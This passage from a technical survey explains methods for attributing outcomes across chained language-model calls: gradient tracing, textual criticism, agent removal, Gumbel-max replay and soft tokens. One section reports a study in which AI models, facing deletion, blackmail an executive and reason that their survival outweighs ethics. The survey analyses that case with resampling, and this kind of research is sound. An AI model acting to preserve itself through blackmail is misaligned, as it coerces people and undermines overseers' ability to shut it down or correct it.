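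We could fix the example by explaining the combined probability of "yes" and "yeah", but only because we know that call B treats them alike. A message of 200 tokens has a vast number of paraphrases, and grouping them correctly requires knowing their downstream values. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues describe a form of credit that would solve the problem. It compares the expected outcome after the chosen action with the expected outcome after another action drawn from the same model. Averaged over those alternatives, the credit equals the difference $V(m) - J$ from the exact gradient, which is called the *advantage* in reinforcement learning. The advantage is 0.25 for both "yes" and "yeah", so switching between them gets no credit. They propose this credit as a goal for extending their approach, since DeltaTrace itself works with log-probabilities. Estimating it would require running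 the alternatives, because one finished text contains no information about where the others would have led.

The papers on these methods mostly make weaker claims than the objection assumes. Walker and Ewetz call CAGE a "structured abstraction" for tracing influence and say it is not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. Pan and colleagues say their scores measure how much information passes from one token to another, not a direct causal effect, though they then rely on deletion tests to link the two. Liang and colleagues define their target from the start as the score of a fixed response. This defence is reasonable when the goal is to find where a statement came from. In the airline example, a reviewer needs to find the booking record behind the insurance claim, and it doesn't matter that the model could have phrased the claim another way.

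The objection is also weaker when there are few ways to say the same thing. Tang and colleagues chose specific, factual claims, such as IDs, dates and amounts. Changing a booking number usually changes the meaning, so explaining the choice of tokens comes close to explaining the choice of content. Ordinary prose between agents can be paraphrased in many more ways, and the prompt words that most affected the phrasing can easily rank above those that affected the decision.

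## Chaining attributions from one agent to the next

A multi-agent system usually gives each *agent* a role and a standing prompt, and passes text from one agent to another. An agent makes a call each time it runs, so a mistake in the final answer may have started several calls earlier. To look for the source, *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to measure how much each message an agent read influenced what it wrote. The method, Gradient-Based Connections, then follows the strongest influence back from the final answer.

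### One weight per message

GBC treats a finished run as a graph in which every node is an agent's output. Suppose an agent has read messages from several others and written the text $O_v$. The probability of that text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. GBC differentiates this product with respect to the embeddings of each incoming message $O_u$:

$$\nabla_{\text{Embed}(O_u)} \prod_{w \in O_v} P(w).$$

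The result has one row per token of the message and one column per embedding dimension. GBC reduces each row to a single score, either by adding up the absolute values of its entries (the L1 norm) or by taking its dot product with the token's embedding. It then takes the mean or the maximum of the token scores, so there are four variants.

The choice can change which message ranks first. Suppose call B in the expense example reads "no" from call A and "dinner limit is £500" from an agent that looks up the rules, and rejects the claim. The word "no" has an L1 norm of 2.0 and a product of 0.3. The four tokens of the other message have L1 norms of 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 4.0, and products of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.6.

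| Variant | "no" | "dinner limit is £500" | Stronger message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean L1 norm | 2.0 | 1.5 | "no" |
| Maximum L1 norm | 2.0 | 4.0 | "dinner limit is £500" |
| Mean product | 0.3 | −0.1 | "no" |
| Maximum product | 0.3 | 0.1 | "no" |

The token "£500" has the largest L1 norm, but its product is negative, so to a first approximation it made the rejection less likely. The L1 norm does not capture this sign. Averaging also penalises long messages. Adding four tokens with no influence to the second message would halve its mean L1 norm to 0.75.

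By default, GBC keeps only the message with the largest weight and repeats the procedure for the agent that wrote it, so it follows one path from the final answer back to the input. CAGE instead adds up all paths through a single text. If an agent read only one message, the weight doesn't affect the path GBC follows.

No gradient crosses a sampling step. Each gradient calculation runs within one call, from the text that an agent wrote back to the embeddings of the text that it read, and a separate calculation then starts in another call. The loss has no derivative either, because it is a written comparison of the system's answer with the correct one. GBC attaches this comparison to the end of the path, and the path would be the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

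GPT-4 then receives these paths, along with the agents' current prompts and tools and the results of earlier rounds. It decides which agents went wrong and rewrites their prompts, mostly by adding warnings with examples of failures. Its instructions include the caution that "the causality in some trajectories is noisy".

The software, AgentChord, saves memory by not storing the intermediate results needed for gradients while it processes an agent's standing prompt. The gradients stay exact because the prompt comes before the messages and can't depend on them. If the prompt takes up 3,000 of 4,000 tokens, this saves about three-quarters of the memory for intermediate results.

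### The probability of the output cancels

GBC differentiates a probability, whereas most methods differentiate its logarithm. If $\pi$ is the probability of the agent's whole output, then

$$\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi.$$

The factor $\pi$ is positive and the same for every message the agent read. It multiplies all four kinds of weight equally, so using the logarithm does not change which message is strongest.

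The logarithm is still safer to compute. If an output has 1,000 tokens with probability 0.9 each, $\pi$ is about $2 \times 10^{-46}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The factor $\pi$ also makes raw weights from different agents impossible to compare, because a longer output usually has a much smaller probability. Scaling the weights at each output to sum to 1 removes this factor. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues show scaled weights, such as 0.2 and 0.8 for the two messages behind one output.

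*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a similar gradient to a single edge, where a judge model reads another model's answer. It takes the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's verdict, multiplies it by each token's embedding, and uses a softmax to divide the reward among the tokens. The factor would matter here, because scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 0.73 and 0.27, but multiplying both by 0.01 would make the shares almost equal.

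### What changes between two calls

Unlike the relaxed surrogates, GBC works when the two models have different vocabularies, because it uses the receiving model's own tokenization and embeddings. But it needs the weights of every receiving model.

However, the tokens the receiver reads may differ from those the sender sampled. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Agent Lightning v1.0*) encountered this while building software that trains agents from records of their calls. In their example, a model writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". The surrounding software turns the tokens into text, and the next call splits the same text into "hav" and "ing". This can happen even when the same model makes both calls.

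An analyst who wants scores for the sender's tokens has to convert them from scores for the receiver's tokens. Suppose call B's gradient gives "hav" a score of 0.6 and "ing" 0.3, but the sender's tokens were "h" and "aving". Dividing each score equally among its letters gives 0.2 to "h" and 0.7 to "aving". The total is still 0.9, but nothing in the gradient justifies an equal split between letters.

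The text itself may change too. A chat template, which adds markers to show who wrote each message, can format a conversation differently as a whole than when its parts are formatted separately. He et al. found that the template for Qwen models can remove a marker from an earlier reply. Programs that read tool calls may correct invalid syntax or rewrite the output before passing it on.

Suppose call A writes three sentences of reasoning and then "no", and a parser forwards only "no" to call B. The gradient in call B assigns no score to the reasoning, which is correct for the link between the calls because call B never received it. But the reasoning may be why call A wrote "no", so a token-level trace needs another attribution inside call A. If the parser also turns "nope" into "no", call A's choice between the two words has no effect on the outcome.

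The score-function estimator needs no correction for such changes, but it must use the probabilities of the tokens that call A actually sampled. He and colleagues warn against a related mistake. Some training software puts the original tokens back into the next prompt to avoid repeating computation, and then evaluates the next response under a prompt that the model never received. An attribution computed that way would have the same fault. When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, only 36% of runs formed one continuous sequence of tokens, although summaries and helper agents caused some of the breaks.

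### Results on two benchmarks

Yang and colleagues first tested GBC on MultiWOZ, a set of customer-service dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar subjects. A manager assigns work to specialised agents, and a responder writes the reply. The optimiser updated the prompts ten times, using 30 training samples in all. Joint goal accuracy is the percentage of turns in which the system's record of what the customer wants is completely correct. The success score is the percentage of dialogues in which the system provides everything the customer asked for.

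| System | Qwen-3-32B, joint goal accuracy | Qwen-3-32B, success | Llama-3.3-70B, joint goal accuracy | Llama-3.3-70B, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 44.4 | 40 | 40.3 | 71 |
| Several agents, original prompts | 28.9 | 80 | 24.3 | 57 |
| GBC, mean L1 norm | 54.4 | 94 | 28.6 | 7 |
| GBC, maximum L1 norm | 53.0 | 95 | 36.7 | 54 |
| GBC, mean product | 51.9 | 83 | 39.0 | 59 |
| GBC, maximum product | 51.0 | 86 | 38.9 | 62 |

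With Qwen, all four variants beat both the original prompts and the single agent on these measures. With Llama, joint goal accuracy improved, but no variant matched the single agent on either measure. The mean L1 norm variant, which gave Qwen its best joint goal accuracy, cut Llama's success score from 57 to 7. One harmful rewrite by the optimiser could have caused this drop, so it doesn't prove that the weights were wrong, but it shows how unreliable the whole procedure can be.

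The second test used the retail tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), where an agent helps a simulated customer change or return orders. A task earns a reward only if the agent takes the right actions and gives the customer all the required information. Qwen's overall reward rose from 13.0% to 24.3% with the two best variants, compared with 22.6% for a single agent. The retail set has 115 tasks, so these percentages correspond to 15, 28 and 26 tasks.

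A lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be due to chance. If the tasks are independent, a score of 24.3 has a standard error of about 4 points. Agents on this benchmark are also inconsistent: Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all of eight attempts. The improvement of 13 tasks over the original prompts is better evidence, but the other two variants solved only 16 and 20 tasks, and nobody could have known in advance which variant to choose.

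### Criticism in place of derivatives

GBC's optimiser could have improved the prompts without accurate weights, because it was given the correct answers and the system's mistakes. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses no weights at all. It sends written criticism, called a "textual gradient", backwards through a chain of calls.

In TextGrad's simplest example, one call answers a question and a second evaluates the answer. TextGrad queries a language model for how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. It then includes this criticism in a query about how the first call's prompt should change. A final query produces the new prompt. If several calls read the same text, TextGrad collects criticism from all of them. The backward pass takes at most one extra call per edge, and it works when the chain includes closed models, simulators and other tools.

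This process computes no derivatives, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe gradients as a metaphor. Suppose that in the expense example, call A writes "yes" and call B then approves a claim that breaks the rules. The criticism might be that call A should name the broken rule. The exact gradient multiplies each message's advantage by its current probability, so it gives such a message almost no weight if call A almost never writes one. The criticism may be more useful than the exact gradient for repairing the system, but it doesn't measure how much the word "yes" contributed to the approval.

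Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether such feedback behaves like a gradient. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations, and in some trials they put wrong answers into the feedback. A real gradient would have pushed the system towards mistakes in those trials, but accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks. Their main tests had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so smaller effects may exist.

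Melcer and colleagues think that the new prompts mostly helped with formatting and general habits, such as reasoning step by step. They traced one successful prompt for the logic puzzles to an incorrect criticism generated by a model. One character's honesty was impossible to determine, but the criticism was that there was a definite answer. The optimiser then produced a strongly worded instruction never to accept "unknown" too early. Accuracy improved because the model solving the puzzles had been answering "unknown" too often.

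The same thing could happen with GBC. GPT-4 could still find a common mistake in a wrong path, and a general warning about it could help whichever agent received it. Yang and colleagues did not compare GBC with the same optimiser given randomly chosen paths, or all the agents' outputs without weights. Such a comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from the attribution.

### Checking the path

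Yang and colleagues did check the paths in another way. On MultiWOZ, they counted a path as accurate if it contained the agents responsible for the dialogue's subjects. If a dialogue was about hotels, the path had to include the hotel agent. The two L1 variants scored highest for both models, and the paper concludes that more accurate attribution goes with better optimisation.

The results for Qwen fit this conclusion, but those for Llama mostly contradict it. On five of the six performance measures, both of Llama's product variants did better than both of its L1 variants.

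The accuracy measure also doesn't test whether the agent caused the failure. If the manager called only the hotel agent, any path through a specialised agent passes, whatever the weights, even if the hotel agent did its job correctly and the responder left out the hotel agent's booking number.

A stricter test would use failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the errors that made the runs fail. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. But a method can do well on it for the wrong reasons. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, the agent stopped writing down its reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with written reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

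### Removing an agent

Another method is to remove an agent, run the system again and measure how the outcome changes. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) does this with teams of four to six agents on tasks that include Minecraft crafting, office work and programming. An agent's *leave-one-out* score is the effect of removing it from the full team. Its Shapley value averages its effect over teams of every size and composition, which takes many more runs.

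These methods give different results when two agents do the same job. Suppose two agents warn call B about a missing receipt, and call B approves 20% of claims after one or two warnings but 90% after none. Removing either agent alone leaves the approval rate at 20%, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. The Shapley value gives each agent half of the 70-percentage-point reduction. GBC could give both warnings large weights, but it would keep only the stronger one. Lu and colleagues saw a similar problem in the office tasks, where two agents had the same role and leave-one-out scores were near zero for most of the team. Across the kinds of intervention they tried, the average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.66 to 0.82, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

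Some systems stop working when an agent is removed. In the expense example, removing call A leaves call B with no input. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) instead averages over what the omitted agent would normally write, which works for every system. In the expense example, this average is an approval rate of 0.65. If call A wrote "no", its contribution is 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.45, which is the advantage $V(m) - J$ in the exact gradient.

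*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* raises a broader objection to reruns, which take a lot of compute and can change everything that later agents read. It proposes using a language model to work out from a single run which statements supported the answer. In a three-agent medical system, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than an exhaustive Shapley calculation and gave a similar ranking (rank correlation 0.81). But a single run doesn't show how the other agents' outputs would change if one agent were removed, and that change is part of the removed agent's effect.

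Asking a language model to predict the effect of the removal is not a reliable substitute either. When Lu and colleagues compared these predictions with real runs on the Minecraft tasks, the two disagreed in 30% to 52% of cases. The model usually predicted success where the reduced team failed, and a stronger model was not consistently better.

Even real interventions don't produce a single ranking of agents. When Lu and colleagues removed agents from teams with a coordinator, most of the importance went to the few agents that the team couldn't work without. When they kept every role but changed the language model behind it, importance was spread much more evenly. They chose which prompts to improve most successfully by measuring the effect of improving each one. Improving one agent's prompt gave an average success rate of 48.0% when they chose the agent this way, using leave-one-out, and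 44.2% when they chose it by the effect of removing it.

An agent can therefore be essential to the team even if a better prompt would help it little. GBC's success at improving prompts is weak evidence that its weights would match the effects of removal. Checking an edge weight directly would require removing or replacing the message on that edge in many runs and comparing the change in the outcome with the weight.

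## Rerunning the discrete system with its noise fixed or redrawn

An analyst who can rerun the chain can change something in call A, let it sample a real message, give that message to call B and look at the outcome, without having to differentiate through the message. If the rerun reuses the original run's random noise, it shows how that particular run would have turned out with the change. To find the change's average effect on the system, the analyst can do many reruns, drawing new noise for each.

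### Replaying a single run

In the earlier run of the expense example, "yes" scored 0.193 higher than "no". If we rerun it with the same noise but lower the logit of "yes" by 0.2, call A writes "no" and the approval probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, even though the derivative in the original run was zero.

A complete replay also fixes call B's noise. Suppose call B approves a claim whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the approval probability. If the recorded number is 0.5, the claim passes after "yes" and fails after "no". If it is 0.15, the claim passes either way.

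Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed this kind of replay for medical decisions. Their Gumbel-max causal model treats every random outcome as a fixed function of its causes and independent Gumbel noise, so one can change a cause and keep the noise. They tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis and a new treatment policy that standard methods wrongly estimated to be better than the existing one. For 10% of the patients, the replay changed a death to a probable survival. One of these cases showed that the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the statistical model of the patients left glucose out. The replay's overall estimate was just as optimistic, since it relied on the same faulty model. Rerunning the actual language-model calls avoids this problem because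 they supply the correct probabilities.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, by Ivi Chatzi and colleagues, applies the same causal model to text. A 200-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 uses ten million noise values, so the researchers store only the state of the random-number generator at each token and regenerate the noise when needed. They need the state at each token because a rerun that started partway through the text with the original seed would begin with the noise for the first token.

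In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and the researchers changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence. With new noise, the rest of the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed exactly the same, but Maeve got her lost love back at the end, whereas Lyra had lost everything. Across 4,000 edited outputs, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than redrawing it did. Text generated with the original noise still diverges partly because the noise is tied to positions in the text. If the new version gains or loses a token, every later position gets noise that originally acted on a different part of the sentence.

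Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to separate direct from total effects. They had a model invent census records, changed a person's sex, and regenerated either the income alone, for the direct effect, or everything between sex and income as well, for the total effect. With Llama 3, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men. This wasn't visible in the original records, where men and women had the same median income. When both calls read the same question, changing it only for call B, with the message fixed, measures its direct effect, and changing it for both calls measures its total effect.

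### Inferring noise that nobody recorded

Logs often contain the text but not the noise behind it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore infer the noise from the text. The token that appeared must have had the largest total, which rules out many noise values but leaves a range of possible ones, so they draw at random from those that remain. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation*, give a short recipe, which they use to train faster text generators. Draw a new standard Gumbel value $\zeta_0$, and another, $\zeta_v$, for every token $v$. The inferred noise is

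$$G_{\text{chosen}} = \zeta_0 - \log P(\text{chosen}), \qquad G_v = -\log\!\big(e^{-\zeta_v} + P(v)\,e^{-\zeta_0}\big) \text{ for the others.}$$

With log-probabilities as the logits, the chosen token's total equals $\zeta_0$, and every other total is lower. A single pass over the finished text gives all the probabilities, so this works for every position at once.

Inferred noise gives a less definite answer than recorded noise. Suppose we know only that call A wrote "yes". Lowering the logit of "yes" by 0.2 changes the message for 8.1% of the noise values that could have produced that "yes", whereas with the noise recorded in the run, the message certainly changes.

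Attributing an output to a component inside call A requires changing the model itself before replaying the text, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL's weights so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome as its location, and many changed unrelated details as well. When they replayed text unrelated to the museum, the new version still differed from the original by 10–15% in edit distance. Part of this difference may come from a few switched tokens that altered everything after them, so the amount of changed text is a poor measure of how much the edit changed inside the model.

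*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) infers noise from human-written text. Its goal is to show students an improved version of their own work that still resembles the original. A model rewrites a student's summary to reach a target score, and a factor $\beta$ scales the inferred noise to control how closely the rewrite resembles the original. If the model gives one of the student's words a probability of 0.001, the method adds 6.9 to that word's noise, which pushes the rewrite strongly towards the same word.

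On a set of school summaries, replaying the noise in an untrained model raised similarity to the original from 0.314 to 0.560, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the model was trained to imitate student writing, similarity reached 0.795, but the rewrites no longer followed the target score. With further training on the scores, similarity was 0.391 with the full method and 0.324 without the noise. The full method matched the target scores almost as well as the version without the noise.

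These rewrites are not strict counterfactuals. Most of the tests on these summaries used a $\beta$ of 0.1, and multiplying ordinary Gumbel noise by 0.1 is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.1. McNichols and colleagues also acknowledge that Gumbel-max is a modelling choice and that students plan and revise instead of sampling one word at a time. An analyst who uses an open model to infer the noise behind a closed model's message has a similar problem, because the inferred noise includes the differences between the two models.

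### A different sampler gives a different answer

Replaying inferred noise requires an assumption about how the sampler works. Interval sampling, which picks a random point on a line divided among the tokens, gives the same probabilities as Gumbel-max. But when those probabilities change and the noise is held fixed, the two methods can change the sampled token in different runs.

If the tokens are ordered yes, no, maybe, the segment for no runs from 0.6 to 0.9, so a point at 0.88 gives no. Lowering the logit of yes by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.476, 0.393 and 0.131. The segment for no then ends at 0.869, so the same point gives maybe. Gumbel-max never switches from no to maybe in this case, because the totals for those two tokens haven't changed.

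| Effect of lowering the logit of yes by 0.5 | Gumbel-max | Interval sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that switch from yes to no | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Runs that switch from yes to maybe | 3.1% | 0% |
| Runs that switch from no to maybe | 0% | 3.1% |
| Change in the approval rate | −0.077 | −0.077 |

For a claimant whose original message was no, Gumbel-max implies that the change would have made no difference. Interval sampling implies a 10% chance that the message would have been maybe, which more than doubles the chance of approval. Oberst and Sontag point out that no data can show which method is right in such cases. They prefer Gumbel-max for a property they call *counterfactual stability*: an outcome can switch to another only if the other's probability has grown by a larger factor. In the example, the probabilities of no and maybe both grow by a factor of 1.31, so a switch from no to maybe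 would violate this condition.

An analyst who has the sampling code and the recorded noise no longer has to assume a sampler. But using another sampler with the same probabilities would still change the attribution for individual runs. Chatzi and colleagues compared the two samplers on Llama 3 8B. With both, text generated from the recorded noise stayed closer to the original than text generated from redrawn noise, but interval sampling preserved less of the original. They also warn that stability no longer holds in general when the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, as it does in many systems.

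In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object to replaying tokens when their meaning depends on the context. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the altered game, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the token noise inferred from the first game makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although its first choice was cautious. If the altered game has more options, the noise for the extra ones isn't defined.

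Their alternative keeps a description of the action, such as "cautious", and makes actions that fit the description more likely in the new context. They tested it by steering GPT2-XL to write about women instead of men in short biographies. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token replay. The comparison favours their method by design, because the method conditions on the profession and the test measures whether the profession changes. For attribution, a change of profession might be the side effect the analyst wants to find. The objection is strongest for chains where one call chooses from a numbered menu, since reordering the menu gives the same token a different meaning.

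### Unbiased derivatives from coupled runs

Shared noise also helps us estimate averages, where the choice of sampler doesn't affect the correct answer. To measure the 0.077 drop in the approval rate with a standard error of 0.01, we need about 4,720 pairs of runs if every run draws its own noise. If the two runs in each pair share their noise in both calls, most pairs end in the same verdict, so about 710 pairs are enough.

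Measuring a derivative this way is harder because it requires a much smaller change. Suppose the true slope is 0.15, and we estimate it by changing the logit of yes by 0.01 and dividing the difference in outcome by 0.01. Pairs of runs with independent noise give estimates with a standard deviation of about 67. Sharing the noise within each pair lowers this to about 4. The standard deviation still grows as the change gets smaller, because the outcomes differ in only a few pairs and those differences are divided by a smaller number.

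Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*, avoid choosing a step size. They run the program once and calculate the rate $w$ at which the probability of a switch would grow if the parameter started to change. They then work out what the program would have produced after such a switch. With $X$ for the original outcome and $Y$ for the outcome after the switch, the estimate is

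$$w\,(Y - X),$$

plus the ordinary derivative if the outcome also depends smoothly on the parameter. *Smoothed perturbation analysis*, a method from the 1980s that *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes, is based on the same idea.

With Gumbel-max, raising the logit of yes by a small amount $\varepsilon$ turns a no or a maybe into a yes with probability $0.6\varepsilon$, so $w$ is 0.6. If we use call B's approval probabilities as the outcomes, a run that wrote no gives 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.42, a run that wrote maybe gives 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.24, and a run that wrote yes gives 0. The average is 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.15, the exact gradient. Call B reads only real tokens, so the estimate doesn't depend on how it would respond to a mixture. Interval sampling produces different switches but the same average, and the choice of sampler affects only how much the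 estimates vary.

Call B returns verdicts, not probabilities, but we can still reduce the variance by averaging the estimates for raising and lowering the logit, with the same noise in both runs of call B. A standard error of 0.015 then takes about 67 runs, compared with 183 for the score-function estimator with a baseline, although each of the 67 requires running call B twice.

Arya and colleagues report a much larger advantage for counting successes in $n$ independent trials, where their estimator's variance grows in proportion to $n$ and the score-function estimator's in proportion to $n^3$. The score-function estimator in that comparison has no baseline. Subtracting the average outcome would reduce its variance growth from $n^3$ to $n^2$, which is still faster than $n$.

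Long messages reduce the advantage. When many switches are possible, Arya and colleagues pick one at random, in proportion to its rate, and follow only that one. This step, which they call *pruning*, keeps the estimate unbiased but adds variance. In the earlier example of a 200-token message with one relevant token, nearly every switch we followed would be irrelevant. We would need about 32,000 runs, compared with 48,500 for the score-function estimator, and each of the 32,000 would need a second run of call B. Trying a switch at every position reduces the number of runs to 67, but each run then needs 200 alternatives, or 13,400 in total. Real text would need more, since a switched token usually alters the words after it.

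The unbiased method also handles one parameter at a time, so it can't score every neuron in a single backward pass. To get a backward pass, Arya and colleagues replace each rare switch with its average effect, which they treat as a small, smooth change. The approximation is exact only if the rest of the program responds linearly across the alternatives, and it includes the straight-through estimator as a special case. Their software, which they tested on simulations such as random walks, requires programmers to rewrite any branch that depends on a random discrete value, such as a step in a chain that sends "maybe" to a human reviewer.

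### Drawing the text again

Macar and colleagues argue that one reasoning text is not enough to explain a model's decision, because the model could have written many others. They cut the text before a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest 100 times, and compare the decisions. The equivalent in a chain is to cut call A's message partway through, sample many endings, and run call B on each version.

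In Macar and colleagues' main case, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which could suggest that a wish to survive caused the blackmail. Macar and colleagues took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. For every sentence, they compared the decisions that followed it with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning.

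Replacing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than for any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the distribution of decisions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no decision with a 65% approval rate, this would shift the rate by roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects.

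The result is good evidence that these *statements* did little to cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence about whether self-preservation was the motive. The emails about the planned wipe remained in the prompt, and a model could act on them without writing that it wanted to survive. Macar and colleagues express a similar reservation because their method doesn't look inside the model.

They also found that inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other texts into the reasoning usually had little effect, while sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. An analyst who edits call A's message by hand may therefore underestimate how much its content matters.

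The main drawback is the number of continuations the method requires. If each reasoning text has 50 sentences, sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes 5,000 continuations per text, or 400,000 for all 80 texts, before any repeated rounds. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring a system as it runs.

People who explain a fixed response can reply that sampling new texts changes the question. If call A wrote yes and call B wrongly approved a claim, an auditor may want to know which part of the claim led to that yes, but 40% of new runs would contain a different word. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly call the results of an intervention without shared noise "unrelated new observations". The reply is less convincing for the blackmail texts, where the question is whether the model would have made the same decision without a particular sentence.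 The original text can't show this, because the model wrote everything after that sentence with it in place.

Replaying the noise lets the text change while keeping a link to the original run, but that link weakens as the text gets longer. Once the wording diverges, the old noise is applied to different words and has much the same effect as new noise, so a single replay of a long text can be as unrepresentative as a single new sample.

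## Whether a model treats a soft token like a sampled one

Reruns send real text to call B, but thousands may be needed. A relaxed surrogate needs only one backward pass, but it describes the running system only if call B responds to a mixture of tokens as it does, on average, to the individual tokens. Researchers disagree about whether language models do this. Some expect a mixture to carry several lines of reasoning at once, while others find that an ordinary model responds mostly to the token with the largest weight.

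### What averaging would require

Write $w_v$ for the weight of token $v$, $E_v$ for its embedding and $f$ for call B's response. The condition is

$$f\Big(\sum_v w_v E_v\Big) = \sum_v w_v\, f(E_v).$$

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, assume this and also that each step depends only on the question and the latest token. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model reasoning in mixtures reaches the same final distribution as the average over many sampled runs.

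A linear function always satisfies the condition, but a language model is not linear. For example, many models rescale each vector to a standard length before every layer. If two embeddings have equal lengths and are at right angles, their average is 71% as long, and the rescaling removes that difference.

The softmax at the end would also break the condition, even if call B were linear up to that point. A mixture would then average the log-odds of approval, which in the expense example are 2.197 after yes, −1.386 after no and 0 after maybe. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they average 0.902, which corresponds to an approval probability of 0.711. The weighted average of the approval probabilities themselves is 0.65.

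In longer messages, even perfect averaging at every position can give the wrong result, because a soft message doesn't preserve which tokens occur together. Suppose call A describes a claim as "not late" or "very punctual", each half the time, and call B approves 90% of claims after either phrase. The soft message is an equal mixture of "not" and "very", followed by an equal mixture of "late" and "punctual", so it also includes "not punctual" and "very late", which call A never writes. If call B approves only 20% of claims after those two phrases, averaging over all four combinations gives 55% instead of 90%.

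### A million steps of reasoning in soft tokens

*Soft Thinking* (2025) lets a model reason with mixtures of tokens without further training. At each reasoning step, the model reads the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one sampled token. It then writes the final answer in ordinary tokens.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners*, recorded nearly a million such steps while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, worked on competition mathematics. They compared the model's next prediction after the soft token with its predictions after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The prediction after the soft token was nearly identical to the one after the most likely token, and its distance from the one after the second most likely token was often close to the maximum possible.

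In the paper's illustration, the model's prediction after a soft token is far from an average of its predictions after each word. The soft token is 56% "so" and 44% "let". The model then gives "I" a probability of 0.901 and "me", a natural word after "let", a probability of less than one in a million. If "me" had a probability of even 0.1 after "let" alone, averaging would give it at least 0.044.

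In ordinary use, one token often has most of the weight, so the mixture would resemble it under almost any rule. Wu and colleagues therefore also chose steps where the two leading tokens led to different predictions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. At each layer, they used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities, to count how many of each token's five most likely continuations appeared among the mixture's top ten. Both counts rose over the first two or three layers. The overlap with the stronger token then grew until it was complete, while the overlap with the weaker one shrank.

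Some shrinkage could occur even with exact averaging, because a continuation that is unlikely after the weaker token might fall out of the top ten. The count alone is therefore weaker evidence than the direct comparison of predictions, though both support the same conclusion. Any continuation with a probability of at least 0.25 after the weaker token would stay in the top ten, because it would keep a probability of at least 0.1 in the average, and at most ten tokens can have that much.

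Wu and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 71.50 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.63 |
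| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 84.62 |

(The 2025 preprint by Wu and colleagues gives 72.13 for the DeepSeek model with soft tokens, but its eight scores average 71.50.)

For the DeepSeek model, soft tokens and greedy decoding have almost the same average score, as expected if the model follows the top token. The match is partly luck, since soft tokens scored five points higher on one mathematics contest and almost five points lower on another. Soft tokens did worse than greedy decoding with QwQ and better with Skywork. The reasoning texts are more informative than the scores. When Wu and colleagues joined the top tokens from the soft steps, the result was much closer to the greedy text than ordinary samples were, although the similarity declined as the text grew longer.

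### Why random noise restored the scores

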